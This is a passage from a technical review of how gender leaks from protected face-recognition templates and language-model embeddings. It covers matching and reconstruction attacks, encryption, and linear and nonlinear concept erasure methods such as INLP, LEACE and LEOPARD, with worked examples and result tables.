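4. The closest matches vote. If most of the 11 closest belong to women, for example, the attacker guesses "woman".

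In one variant, the attacker averages the similarity scores of the ten most similar men and of the ten most similar women, instead of taking a vote, and chooses the group with the higher average. Other variants give the closest matches more weight.

The attack makes a modest assumption, that the attacker has a working copy of the protection software, and doesn't require the attacker to understand it or train anything. *Privacy Evaluation Protocols* had already criticized most earlier evaluations for violating Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should be secure even if everything about it except the key is public.

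The attack works because face recognition systems tend to give two strangers a higher similarity score if they have the same gender. The tendency is strongest among the highest scores, so when a system wrongly matches two people, they usually share a gender. Researchers call this effect broad homogeneity.

A protection method that preserves recognition accuracy is likely to preserve this effect too. Photographs of one person must still score as similar, and most pairs of strangers as dissimilar. But the two score ranges overlap, so the strangers who looked most alike before protection tend to look alike afterwards. Osorio-Roig and colleagues confirmed this on LFW, where same-gender pairs of strangers still scored somewhat higher under both methods.

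The attacker here has never seen the target and succeeds because the target resembles strangers. The limit that Öztürk and colleagues derive, that a template that fixes identity also fixes gender, doesn't explain this success, because it applies to someone who can recognise the target. The attack also might not work against every system. Osorio-Roig and colleagues cite evidence that a face recogniser can rely on features unrelated to gender and race, with some loss of accuracy. They also note that commercial iris recognition systems don't show broad homogeneity, although other researchers have predicted gender from iris images.

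### What matching recovered

Osorio-Roig and colleagues took the attacker's faces and the target templates from different databases, excluding pairs of databases that had people in common. The PFRNet team supplied its own protected templates, and the PE-MIU templates came from the public code. For comparison, Osorio-Roig and colleagues trained four standard classifiers on the protected templates: a nearest-neighbour classifier and three support vector machines (SVMs), which differed in the shape of the boundary they could draw between the groups.

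| Method | Attacker's faces | Target templates | Best classifier, no protection | Best classifier, protected | Best matching result, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFRNet | LFW | Adience | 91.0% | 79.7% | 83.7% |
| PFRNet | Adience | LFW | 96.9% | 76.4% | 80.0% |
| PFRNet | Adience | CelebA | 94.5% | 63.2% | 82.2% |
| PFRNet | CelebA | Adience | 91.4% | 86.0% | 72.9% |
| PE-MIU | LFW | Adience | 91.3% | 64.1% | 90.8% |
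| PE-MIU | LFW | ColorFeret | 96.2% | 70.9% | 87.4% |
| PE-MIU | Adience | LFW | 96.7% | 63.1% | 89.0% |
| PE-MIU | Adience | ColorFeret | 89.0% | 62.1% | 83.3% |
| PE-MIU | ColorFeret | LFW | 98.2% | 57.6% | 94.4% |
| PE-MIU | ColorFeret | Adience | 89.5% | 59.2% | 89.7% |

Each figure is the best of several settings, so it slightly overstates the attacker's success. With one setting fixed across all pairings, matching averaged 89.0% on PE-MIU (using the 50 closest matches) and 79.5% on PFRNet (using the 10 closest).

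Osorio-Roig and colleagues contrast these averages with 52.4% on PE-MIU and 65.2% on PFRNet for standard classifiers, with LFW and Adience alternating as the attacker's dataset and the target. But both figures come from an SVM with a sigmoid kernel, the weakest of the four classifiers in these pairings. With the strongest classifier, the contrast is still large for PE-MIU but mostly disappears for PFRNet. On PFRNet, an SVM with a different kernel reached 79.7% and 75.4% in the same two pairings, about four points below matching. PFRNet had prevented logistic regression from predicting gender, but a nonlinear classifier could recover much of it without any special attack.

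Matching seems to do better than the classifiers on PE-MIU because it realigns the shuffled templates. The standard nearest-neighbour classifier also looks for similar templates, but it scored only 58% to 62%, presumably because it compared them position by position. When the attacker used PE-MIU's own comparison function and looked only at the closest match, accuracy was 80% to 91%. On Adience, matching did about as well as the best classifier did on unprotected templates, so the shuffling gave almost no protection against matching there.

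In the attack on PFRNet with LFW faces, the closest match had the right gender 77.1% of the time, and a majority vote of 11 matches raised this to 82.5%. The vote would be right about 98% of the time if the matches were independent and each had the right gender 77.1% of the time. The actual gain is smaller because lower-ranked matches are less reliable, and probably also because some faces resemble many people of the other gender, which makes several matches wrong at once. Accuracy dropped when about 200 matches voted, to 76.1% in this pairing.

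Matching was least accurate, at about 71% to 73% with few matches, when the attacker used CelebA faces against PFRNet, which had been trained on CelebA. Osorio-Roig and colleagues attribute this to people who appear in both PFRNet's training set and the attacker's collection, since PFRNet may suppress gender more effectively for faces it was trained on. This explanation isn't fully convincing, because they also state that the PFRNet team trained and applied the method on separate parts of CelebA, and because an SVM trained on the same CelebA templates scored 86.0%, the best result for any attack on PFRNet. Gender was still readable from those templates, though less so from their similarity scores, so an evaluation that used only matching would have understated the leakage by 13 points.

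Later experiments found that classifiers can also learn to predict gender despite the shuffling. *Shielding Latent Face Representations From Privacy Attacks* reports gender accuracies of 72% to 88% on templates shuffled in the same way. The higher figures come from a dataset with about 72,000 photographs of only 80 people, so the classifier may have partly relied on recognising individuals. On a second dataset, with 597 people, accuracy was 72% to 74%.

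### Reconstructing faces from shuffled templates

An attacker who can turn a protected template back into a face can read gender, age and ethnicity from the picture. In *Reversing Deep Face Embeddings with Probable Privacy Protection*, Osorio-Roig, Gerlitz and colleagues (2023) tried this attack on PE-MIU with embeddings from ArcFace and ElasticFace. They gave shuffled embeddings to a network that others had trained to reconstruct faces from ordinary ones. They counted a reconstruction as a success if the recognition system accepted it as the original person.

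Nearly every reconstruction from unprotected embeddings succeeded. When PE-MIU split each embedding into 32 blocks of 16 numbers and shuffled all the blocks in a different order for each person, only about 0.1% of reconstructions passed at a false match rate of 0.1%. With four blocks of 128 numbers, 19% passed for ArcFace and 24% for ElasticFace. Classifiers trained on ordinary embeddings predicted gender from the reconstructed faces with 49% to 55% accuracy for the two smallest block sizes, and with up to 64% for the largest.

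Reconstruction also succeeded less often when more blocks changed places. With 16 blocks, it succeeded 89% of the time for ArcFace and 98% for ElasticFace when only four blocks moved. When all 16 moved, it never succeeded at the same threshold.

These results are weak evidence that PE-MIU with small blocks is safe, because the reconstruction network was not trained on shuffled embeddings and the attacker did not try to restore the order. The matching attack had already recovered gender from PE-MIU templates about 89% of the time, though with different recognition networks.

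Osorio-Roig, Gerlitz and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows the seed of the random number generator can also put the shuffled blocks back in order, and should then succeed almost every time. An attacker without the seed can try different orders. Four blocks have only 24 possible orders and eight have 40,320, which a computer can easily try. Sixteen blocks have about 21 trillion, and 32 have about 2.6 × 10^35, far too many to try.

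### Training a network to undo the protection

*FaceLinkGen* gives the attacker the training that the 2023 reconstruction network lacked. It examines systems in which a phone transforms a photograph before sending it to a server, to hide the face while still letting the server recognise the person. The attacker is the server's operator, who can run any number of photographs through the transformation.

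The attack uses two copies of the same face recognition network. The teacher, t, stays fixed and receives ordinary photographs. The student, s, receives the protected versions and learns to produce the embeddings that the teacher produces from the originals. For a photograph x and a protection method P, training minimizes

L = 1 − cos(s(P(x)), t(x)).

The cosine is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction, so the loss is zero when the student has fully undone the protection. The approach resembles Song and Shmatikov's converter for censored representations. Once the student works, the attacker can feed its output to a network that generates faces from embeddings, or predict attributes from it directly.

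*FaceLinkGen* tested three protection methods on 2,000 people who were not in the training data. PartialFace removes the coarse visual information that people rely on and shuffles the rest. MinusFace subtracts a reconstruction of the face from the photograph and shuffles what remains. DecoyFace replaces the information that a reconstruction attack would use with another person's face. The commercial service Face++ accepted faces regenerated from the protected data as the original person 99.4% of the time for PartialFace, 98.0% for MinusFace and 81.0% for DecoyFace. The DecoyFace result comes from a reimplementation because no public code was available.

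The attack also recovered attributes without generating a face. After training the student, the researchers added a small classifier to it and trained the combined network on labelled faces. The table compares this network's accuracy on protected inputs with the accuracy of the same kind of classifier on ordinary photographs.

| Input | Gender | Race (seven groups) | Age group | Average error in age |
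|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 94.3% | 71.3% | 60.3% | 4.4 years |
| PartialFace | 93.5% | 68.6% | 56.6% | 4.9 years |
| MinusFace | 92.5% | 65.0% | 54.4% | 5.3 years |
| DecoyFace | 89.4% | 62.2% | 53.4% | 5.7 years |

These results show that a transformation can make a face unrecognisable to people and still leave nearly all the gender information available to a trained network. They don't refute a claim of attribute removal, because the three methods were designed to hide a face's appearance, not its gender or age specifically. *FaceLinkGen* did not test PFRNet or PE-MIU, so it provides no direct evidence about either.

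*FaceLinkGen* also found that PartialFace and MinusFace had passed earlier tests because the attacking networks were poorly trained. The developers of both systems had trained a network to reconstruct the photographs pixel by pixel, and it failed. *FaceLinkGen* got the same result with the original MinusFace training recipe, and Face++ accepted fewer than 1% of the reconstructions. After adding a normalization step and changing the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights, it raised the acceptance rate to 99.8% for MinusFace and 100% for PartialFace. Against DecoyFace, even the improved pixel-by-pixel attack succeeded only 1.4% of the time, because it reconstructed the decoy's face.

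### Encrypting the whole template

If a useful template nearly always reveals gender, designers can encrypt the whole template instead of trying to remove gender alone. Osorio-Roig and colleagues recommend this kind of protection, and *FaceLinkGen* suggests secret keys or formal cryptography. With ordinary encryption, the system would have to decrypt templates before comparing them. Homomorphic encryption avoids this problem because it allows a computer to add and multiply encrypted numbers. A server can calculate the similarity of two encrypted templates, but only the holder of the secret key can decrypt the result.

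*Shielding Latent Face Representations From Privacy Attacks* compressed each face embedding to 64 numbers, encrypted it homomorphically, and then applied PolyProtect, which transforms groups of numbers with polynomials whose coefficients differ between users. On two datasets and two recognition networks, the accuracy of predicting gender fell from 95–98% to 50–52%, while the accuracy of identifying people fell by at most 2.5 percentage points. The AUROC for predicting age, gender and ethnicity was between 0.46 and 0.52. Calculating one encrypted similarity took 1.1 seconds with 64 numbers and 9.5 seconds with 512. *FaceLinkGen* cites an earlier encrypted system that needed only 2.83 milliseconds per pair of faces, so speed depends heavily on the design.

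No removal method in this section combines such low leakage with such good recognition, but the attribute test adds little evidence that the templates are protected. The attacker was an SVM that read the characters of the encrypted text. Well-encrypted text looks random to anyone without the key, so an SVM would fail whatever the template contained. The protection depends on the mathematics of the encryption scheme and on how well the operator guards the key.

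PolyProtect is meant as a second line of defence in case the key leaks. It may make the original embedding harder to reconstruct, but it doesn't hide attributes. On compressed templates with PolyProtect and no encryption, classifiers still predicted gender with 90% to 97% accuracy.

Encryption therefore protects people from thieves and from a cloud provider without the key, but a company that holds the key can still infer its customers' ethnic origin. Removing that information from the template would prevent this.

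Access to comparisons can also leak attributes, even if the templates stay encrypted. If a system returns similarity scores for any photographs someone submits, an attacker can submit labelled faces and run the matching attack without the key. Even without scores, an answer of "accepted" or "rejected" may be enough. Osorio-Roig and colleagues measured how often the attacker's closest face would be accepted as the target under PFRNet and PE-MIU. With the threshold set for a false match rate of 0.1%, it was accepted for more than 99% of targets in every pairing of databases. At 0.001%, the share ranged from 0.01% to 61%. A strict threshold therefore helps in some settings, and limiting how many faces one person can try would also help.

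## Linear erasure, the method that comes with a proof

Tests of adversarial training, PFRNet and PE-MIU showed only that the attackers tried did badly, and better attackers later did well. As Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) recount in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, many researchers responded by aiming only to stop linear classifiers from recovering the unwanted information. That goal is modest, but a method can be proven to reach it. These methods leave the network unchanged and apply one fixed linear map to every embedding it produces. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers replaced a trial-and-error procedure for finding this map with a formula.

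### Deleting one direction at a time

A linear classifier's score, w·x + b, depends only on the component of the embedding x along the weight vector w. Deleting that component makes the classifier useless. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) built a procedure on this, called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute.
2. Delete the component along its weights from every embedding, by replacing x with x − w(w·x)/(w·w).
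3. Train a new classifier on the result, and repeat until no classifier beats guessing.

"Null It Out" tested INLP on GloVe, a collection of vectors that each represent one English word. Words were labelled male-biased or female-biased according to the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". A linear SVM separated the two groups perfectly before INLP, but its accuracy fell to 49.3% after 35 rounds. Ten rounds of INLP, which learns its directions from data, lowered accuracy to 54.4%, while deleting ten directions picked by hand, such as the difference between "woman" and "man", left it at 80.7%.

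After the 35 rounds, a neural network with one hidden layer still predicted the label with 85.0% accuracy. An SVM with a nonlinear kernel did no better than chance, so anyone who tested only the SVM would have wrongly concluded that nonlinear classifiers couldn't recover the label either.

INLP's main practical problem is that each round deletes another dimension, along with whatever else that dimension encoded. On short biographies embedded by the language model BERT, hiding the subject's gender took 300 classifiers, and accuracy at predicting the subject's profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

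### One direction instead of a hundred

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, found that INLP deletes more than it needs to because it picks the wrong directions. They set up a contest like the one in adversarial training, but with a linear classifier on one side and, on the other, an eraser that can only delete k directions from a finished embedding:

min over classifiers w, max over projections P that delete k directions, of the loss of w on Px.

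If the classifier is a linear regression, the best single direction to delete is the covariance between the embedding and the attribute. INLP instead deletes the regression's weight vector, which generally points in a different direction. "Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure" reports no such formula for classification, so its method, R-LACE, alternates between updating the classifier and updating the projection. It allows weighted averages of projections during the search to make the search easier.

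| Method, on BERT biographies | Directions deleted | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% |

Always guessing the more common gender gives 53.5% accuracy. R-LACE therefore matched INLP by removing one direction instead of about a hundred, with almost no loss in profession accuracy. Nonlinear classifiers could still predict gender from GloVe word vectors with over 90% accuracy.

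The experiment also included BERT models trained with gradient reversal. By the end of training, their adversaries predicted gender with close to chance accuracy, but new classifiers predicted it with more than 99% accuracy. This was a far worse failure than Elazar and Goldberg had seen with tweets.

A simpler method needs no classifier. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) uses Mean Projection, which removes the direction between the average embeddings of the two groups. It hid a word's group from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did, and it changed the other relationships between words less.

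### Why equal averages are enough

*LEACE* proves that an attribute is linearly guarded exactly when every group has the same average embedding, which is why removing one direction can be enough.

First, suppose every group has the same average embedding m. Take any linear classifier and any convex loss, such as log loss. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss over a set of scores is at least the loss at the average score.

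1. Replace each person's score with the average score of their group. By Jensen's inequality, this cannot increase the loss.
2. Because the score is linear, a group's average score equals the score of its average embedding, w·m + b.
3. That number is the same for every group, so a classifier that ignores the embedding and always outputs w·m + b does at least as well as the original one.

No linear classifier can therefore beat the best constant guess, so the attribute is linearly guarded.

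Now suppose that the averages differ. Take two groups, with the attribute Z coded as 0 or 1, average embeddings m₀ and m₁, and a share p of people with Z = 1. The best constant guess has w = 0 and gives everyone the probability p. At that point, the gradient of the average log loss with respect to w is

average of (p − Z)x = −Cov(x, Z) = −p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀).

This is not zero, so moving w slightly towards m₁ − m₀ reduces the loss below that of the constant guess, and the attribute is not guarded. With more than two groups, the same argument works for one group against all the others.

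The middle expression also gives a practical test, because the averages are equal exactly when every number in the embedding has zero covariance with Z. A developer can calculate these covariances and remove them without training a classifier. The theorem also shows that Mean Projection guarantees linear guardedness, which its developers had observed but not proved.

### The smallest change that equalizes the averages

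Many linear maps make the averages equal, including one that sets every embedding to zero. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the embeddings least. Let μ be the average embedding, S the covariance matrix of the embeddings, and s = Cov(x, Z). For an attribute with two values, the map is

r(x) = x − s (sᵀS⁻¹s)⁻¹ sᵀS⁻¹ (x − μ),

where sᵀ is s written as a row. If S has no inverse, a pseudoinverse takes its place.

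The expression g(x) = sᵀS⁻¹(x − μ) is the best linear prediction, from the embedding, of how far Z is from its average. LEACE regresses each number in the embedding on g and subtracts the part that g predicts.

This removes all covariance with Z because any weighted sum aᵀx has the same covariance with g as with Z:

Cov(aᵀx, g) = aᵀSS⁻¹s = aᵀs = Cov(aᵀx, Z).

Anything uncorrelated with g is therefore uncorrelated with Z. The change is the smallest possible because, of all linear functions of x that are uncorrelated with g, the residual of a least-squares regression is the closest to x in mean square. Belrose and colleagues prove the same for attributes with more than two values and for a broad class of distance measures.

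Take an example with two numbers per embedding, averages of zero, and

S = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], s = (0.5, 0).

Each number has variance 2, the two have covariance 1, and only x₁ is correlated with Z. Then

sᵀS⁻¹ = (1/3, −1/6) and sᵀS⁻¹s = 1/6,

so that

r(x) = (x₁, x₂) − (0.5, 0) × 6 × (x₁/3 − x₂/6) = (0.5x₂, x₂).

LEACE has replaced x₁ with 0.5x₂, the best linear estimate of x₁ from x₂. Since x₂ already had zero covariance with Z, 0.5x₂ does too, and the attribute is linearly guarded.

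The table compares the methods on the same example. INLP uses least-squares classifiers here, and the last column gives the average squared distance between old and new embeddings.

| Method | New embedding | Covariance with Z | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | (x₁ + 2x₂)/5 × (1, 2) | (0.1, 0.2) | 1.2 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 4 |
| Delete the direction of s | (0, x₂) | (0, 0) | 2 |
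| LEACE | (0.5x₂, x₂) | (0, 0) | 1.5 |

INLP's first round deletes the direction (2, −1), which leaves some covariance, and its second round deletes everything else. Mean Projection deletes the direction of s, which guards the attribute but changes the embedding more than LEACE does.

The advantage over Mean Projection disappears when a linear classifier is retrained without regularization after erasure. Holstege and colleagues prove that such a classifier makes the same predictions after any eraser that deletes the same directions. In the example, the classifier can use only x₂, whether the erased embedding is (0, x₂) or (0.5x₂, x₂). The smaller change matters when later layers stay fixed, because they were trained on embeddings that had not been erased.

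### Unequal spreads

Groups with equal averages can still differ in other ways. In the example, suppose the two groups are the same size and x₂ is normally distributed around zero in both, with variance 0.4 when Z = 0 and 3.6 when Z = 1. The overall variance is still 2 and the other covariances can stay the same, so the LEACE map doesn't change and its guarantee still holds. But the rule "answer 1 if |x₂| > 1" is right for 60% of people with Z = 1 and 89% of those with Z = 0, a balanced accuracy of 74%. A neural network can compute |x₂| with only two hidden units.

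*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extends the theorem to such cases. If the groups also have the same average for every square and every product of two numbers, no quadratic classifier beats a constant guess. The same pattern holds for higher powers. PFRNet's training loss compared the squares but not the products.

Equalizing these averages can make the hidden attribute easier to predict. QLEACE, a method for equalizing them, applies a different map to each group, and the choice of map can itself leave traces of the group. When Quirke and Belrose used it to hide the type of object in images, modern image classifiers eventually predicted the type better than they did from unaltered images. The researchers conclude that the known quadratic methods are unreliable.

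### Hiding gender in biographies

Belrose and colleagues compared LEACE with INLP and R-LACE on BERT embeddings of the biographies. Only LEACE reduced the accuracy of logistic regression to chance with a small change to the embeddings, although R-LACE came close. LEACE was also about 100 times faster.

Erasure also made a profession classifier treat men and women more equally. For each profession, the gap is the difference between the share of women and the share of men whose profession the classifier predicted correctly. The root mean square of this gap over professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while overall accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. Retraining the classifier on the erased embeddings raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap again, to 0.158.

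The theorem allows this, because equal averages over the whole dataset don't imply equal averages among nurses or among surgeons. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues had already warned that gender might remain readable within a single profession. They modified INLP to train each round's classifier on one randomly chosen profession.

### Where the guarantee stops

In practice, developers estimate μ, S and s from a sample, and the averages are exactly equal only on that sample. He, Li and colleagues (2026), who apply LEACE to chest X-rays and celebrity photographs in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, point out that a fully trained logistic regression must therefore give every example in that sample the same score. Its AUROC there is exactly 0.5, which confirms that the software works but provides no evidence about new people. On new data the averages will differ slightly, and they may differ a lot if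 the data come from another population.

The theorem also concerns convex losses, so it doesn't rule out a linear score that ranks the groups better than chance. Suppose that x is always 0 in one group, while in the other it is 2 for a third of people and −1 for the rest. x averages zero in both groups, so the attribute is linearly guarded. But two thirds of the time, a random member of the second group has a higher −x than a random member of the first, so −x has an AUROC of 0.67.

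Some leakage of this kind shows up in practice. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) erased the grammatical role of each word from BERT embeddings. A new linear probe still predicted the role correctly 14.3% of the time, compared with 11.4% for always guessing the most common of the 41 roles. The gap could be due to sampling differences or to the use of accuracy, which the theorem doesn't cover.

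Another limit is that a linear model's predictions can reveal information about the attribute even when the model is trained on a guarded embedding. Researchers had assumed that this could not happen. Ravfogel and colleagues examined the assumption for log-linear guardedness, which is guardedness against linear classifiers that turn their scores into probabilities. They prove that when the model chooses between two labels, its prediction leaks no more than the embedding does, provided that the attacker's classifiers can output only two probability values. With more than two labels, the assumption can fail completely.

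Their counterexample is a set of points in four clusters, one in each quadrant of a plane. The top-right and bottom-left clusters have attribute 1, and the other two have attribute 0. If the clusters are the same size and lie symmetrically, both groups average to the centre, and no linear classifier beats a constant guess. A linear model with four labels can still identify the quadrant by computing four linear scores and picking the highest. A second linear classifier that receives the quadrant as four yes-or-no inputs can then give the right attribute every time. This combination works because picking the highest score is a nonlinear step.

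Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on BERT representations of biographies, treated with R-LACE. Linear classifiers could predict gender at most two percentage points better than always guessing the majority gender. They then trained two linear models as a chain. The first assigned each biography one of several labels, and the second predicted gender from that label. With four to eight labels, the chain recovered gender almost perfectly.

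The first model in this chain was trained to produce labels that reveal gender, not to predict professions. In a related test, ordinary classifiers that chose between two professions revealed far less about gender. The chain is in effect a small neural network, so for privacy the result mostly confirms that nonlinear attackers succeed. The result matters more for language models, whose last layer is a linear model that chooses among thousands of words. Erasing a concept just before that layer doesn't guarantee that the chosen words won't reveal it.

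### Testing what a model relies on

Linear erasure may still be useful for studying or changing a model's behaviour. Information that remains after erasure is a privacy risk if anyone can extract it, but it affects behaviour only if the network's later layers use it. Belrose and colleagues cite evidence that networks often encode features along linear directions, which suggests that removing these features linearly can change what the network does.

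Amnesic probing is a test based on this idea. Researchers erase a property from one layer of a language model, let the remaining layers run, and measure how much the model's predictions worsen. Any damage could worsen predictions, even if the model didn't use the property, so the test includes a control that deletes the same number of random directions.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues ran the test on BERT, which predicted words with 94.1% accuracy before any erasure.

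| Property erased | Accuracy after INLP | Random control for INLP | Accuracy after LEACE | Random control for LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role (41 classes) | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Fine part of speech (45 classes) | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Coarse part of speech (12 classes) | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

INLP needed between 240 and 779 projections. For two of the three grammatical properties, random deletions did even more damage, so the fall in accuracy can't be attributed to losing the property. LEACE needed at most 45 projections, and random deletions on that scale barely affected BERT, so most of the drop comes from losing the property. Supplying the true labels again raised accuracy after LEACE to about 97%.

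The choice of eraser can also change the conclusion about where a model uses a property. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one BERT layer at a time, INLP had its greatest effect at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11.

### Erasure at every layer

If a property is missing from only one layer, later layers may be able to work it out again from what remains. Belrose and colleagues therefore devised concept scrubbing, which erases it from every layer:

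1. Run labelled text up to the first layer and fit a LEACE map to the embeddings there.
2. Apply the map and pass the erased embeddings through the layer.
3. Fit a new map to the output, and continue in this way to the last layer.

The order matters because erasure at one layer changes the embeddings at all later ones, so maps fitted separately to the unmodified model might not fully erase the property. INLP is too destructive for this purpose, because applying it to several layers makes a language model produce gibberish.

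"LEACE: Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form" scrubbed part-of-speech information from seven language models in the LLaMA and Pythia families, using labels from another program. About 4.2 million tokens (words or pieces of words) were used to fit the maps, and the same number to test them. The table gives each model's loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The last column is the loss from predicting each token by its frequency alone. SAL, an earlier method, also guarantees linear guardedness, but like Mean Projection it ignores correlations between the numbers in an embedding.

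| Model | No erasure | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Token frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
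| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Random erasure had almost no effect, while LEACE more than doubled every model's loss. Belrose and colleagues take this as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. Losses were even higher under SAL, which they attribute to damage to other features. They note that using SAL alone would have led them to overestimate how much parts of speech matter.

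The LEACE figures may be overestimates too. Three of the four Pythia models did worse than predictions based on token frequencies alone, although a model that had lost only its grasp of grammar should do better. Part of the damage probably occurs because later layers receive inputs unlike any in training. In early experiments, LEACE made the embeddings in some models grow without limit, which the team fixed by blending LEACE's map with SAL's. Part of speech is also a very broad property, and the team wanted tests on much narrower concepts.

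*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) raises doubts about the linear assumption itself. The researchers tested INLP and R-LACE on BERT's ability to match verbs to singular or plural subjects, and compared them with methods that switch a property to its opposite instead of removing it. They used independent probes to measure how completely each method changed the property and how much it disturbed another one. The removal methods were much less reliable at every layer. Linear methods worked best in later layers and nonlinear ones in early and middle layers, which suggests that linear erasure misses more in the middle of a network. They did not test LEACE.

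LEACE has nevertheless become a standard tool. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, uses it to estimate how much a symptom mentioned in a text affects a model's diagnosis. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) uses it to remove the source or language of a document from its embedding, so that similarity between documents depends more on content. This helped most when the unwanted property lay along one of the main directions in which the embeddings varied.

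These uses keep the network fixed. The case for linear erasure is weaker when the network is trained further. Quirke and Belrose trained image classifiers from scratch on pictures that LEACE had altered so that every class had the same average. The classifiers consistently learned more slowly and ended with a higher loss, but they could still learn from the nonlinear differences that remained. Belrose and colleagues leave open whether a language model trained with concept scrubbing in place would learn to encode the erased property nonlinearly instead.

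## Erasure aimed at every classifier, not only linear ones

Since 2022, researchers have tried to extend erasure to the nonlinear classifiers that LEACE doesn't stop. With the newest methods, most classifiers trained to recover the attribute do little better than chance, but the methods don't guarantee that a trained network has removed it.

### Erasing in a space of nonlinear features

A linear classifier can use squares and products if someone computes them first. For an embedding of two numbers, a and b, take the list of features

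Φ = (1, √2a, √2b, a², b², √2ab).

A linear classifier that reads this list can compute any quadratic function of a and b, including the product ab, which PFRNet's training loss ignored. Such lists get very long for real embeddings. Many methods need only the dot product of two lists, however, and a function called a kernel gives that directly. Here the kernel is

k(x, y) = (x·y + 1)² = Φ(x)·Φ(y).

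The Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), corresponds to an infinitely long list.

In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) applied R-LACE's contest to this space. The eraser deletes one direction from the feature list, and a linear classifier tries to predict the attribute from the rest. An exact solution takes time proportional to the fourth power of the number of examples, so they approximated the kernel with a shorter list of features. They then trained a small neural network to turn each original embedding into one whose features match those left after erasure.

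Ravfogel and colleagues tested kernelized erasure on gender in GloVe and BERT embeddings. After linear erasure, a kernel classifier still predicted gender with over 99% accuracy. Kernelized erasure prevented this when the classifier used the same kernel as the eraser, but classifiers with other kernels could still recover gender. They concluded that nonlinear erasure was still an open problem.

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) explains that kernelized erasure fails because it gives linear guardedness only within one list of features. An attacker can still combine those features nonlinearly, just as a neural network can combine the numbers in an embedding treated with LEACE.

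### Making the groups overlap

FaRM (2022) and KRaM (2023), both by Somnath Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, use rate-distortion theory, which measures how many bits it takes to store a set of vectors to a given precision. Widely spread vectors take more bits. FaRM trains a neural network to spread out the embeddings within each group, so that the groups become hard to tell apart. KRaM is a kernel-based version.

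Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, object that both methods learn invertible functions, which become only nearly non-invertible after training. An invertible function can't delete information, and an attacker who knows the function can undo it. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, tested this attack on a different invertible method, which equalizes the averages and covariances of a language model's embeddings for toxic and non-toxic prompts. New classifiers detected toxicity with 86.8% accuracy from the original embeddings, 71.3% from the altered ones, and 84.9% after the alteration was undone.

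Saillenfest and Lemberger's own method, LEOPARD, deletes directions from the embedding, so it is not invertible. It chooses which directions to delete so as to minimize the remaining distance between the groups' average features under a Gaussian kernel. That distance is zero only if the groups have the same distribution. LEOPARD therefore extends LEACE's condition, that the groups have equal averages, from the embedding to its nonlinear features. The version in the table applies LEACE first. All the results are for BERT embeddings of biographies.

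| Method | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD, keeping 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, keeping 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Guessing | 53.5% | 33.5% |

Reducing gender accuracy to near chance lowered main-task accuracy here by far more than the one or two points lost with linear erasure on the same kind of data. The loss was smaller for tweets, where FaRM and KRaM reduced race accuracy from 88.0% to 53.7% and sentiment accuracy only from 75.8% to 73.9%. The attackers were small networks from the scikit-learn library, and stronger attackers later did better.

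### A single measure for every kind of dependence

Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, relies on the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). Let φᵢ be the features of the embedding R, and ψⱼ the features of the attribute C. HSIC adds up the squared covariances of all pairs:

HSIC(R, C) = Σᵢⱼ Cov(φᵢ(R), ψⱼ(C))².

If the features are the numbers in the embedding, these are the covariances that LEACE removes. With a Gaussian kernel, the sum covers infinitely many features and is zero only if R and C are independent. Kernels with this property are called characteristic. With such a kernel, if the groups' distributions differ at all, the average of some combination of the features differs between groups, so at least one covariance is not zero.

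Given n examples, the usual estimate is

(1/n²) trace(KHLH).

The matrix K contains the kernel similarity of every pair of embeddings, and L does the same for their attribute labels. H is the identity matrix minus 1/n in every entry, and multiplying by it subtracts averages. The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. For two groups of equal size, with L equal to 1 for pairs from the same group and 0 otherwise, the estimate simplifies to

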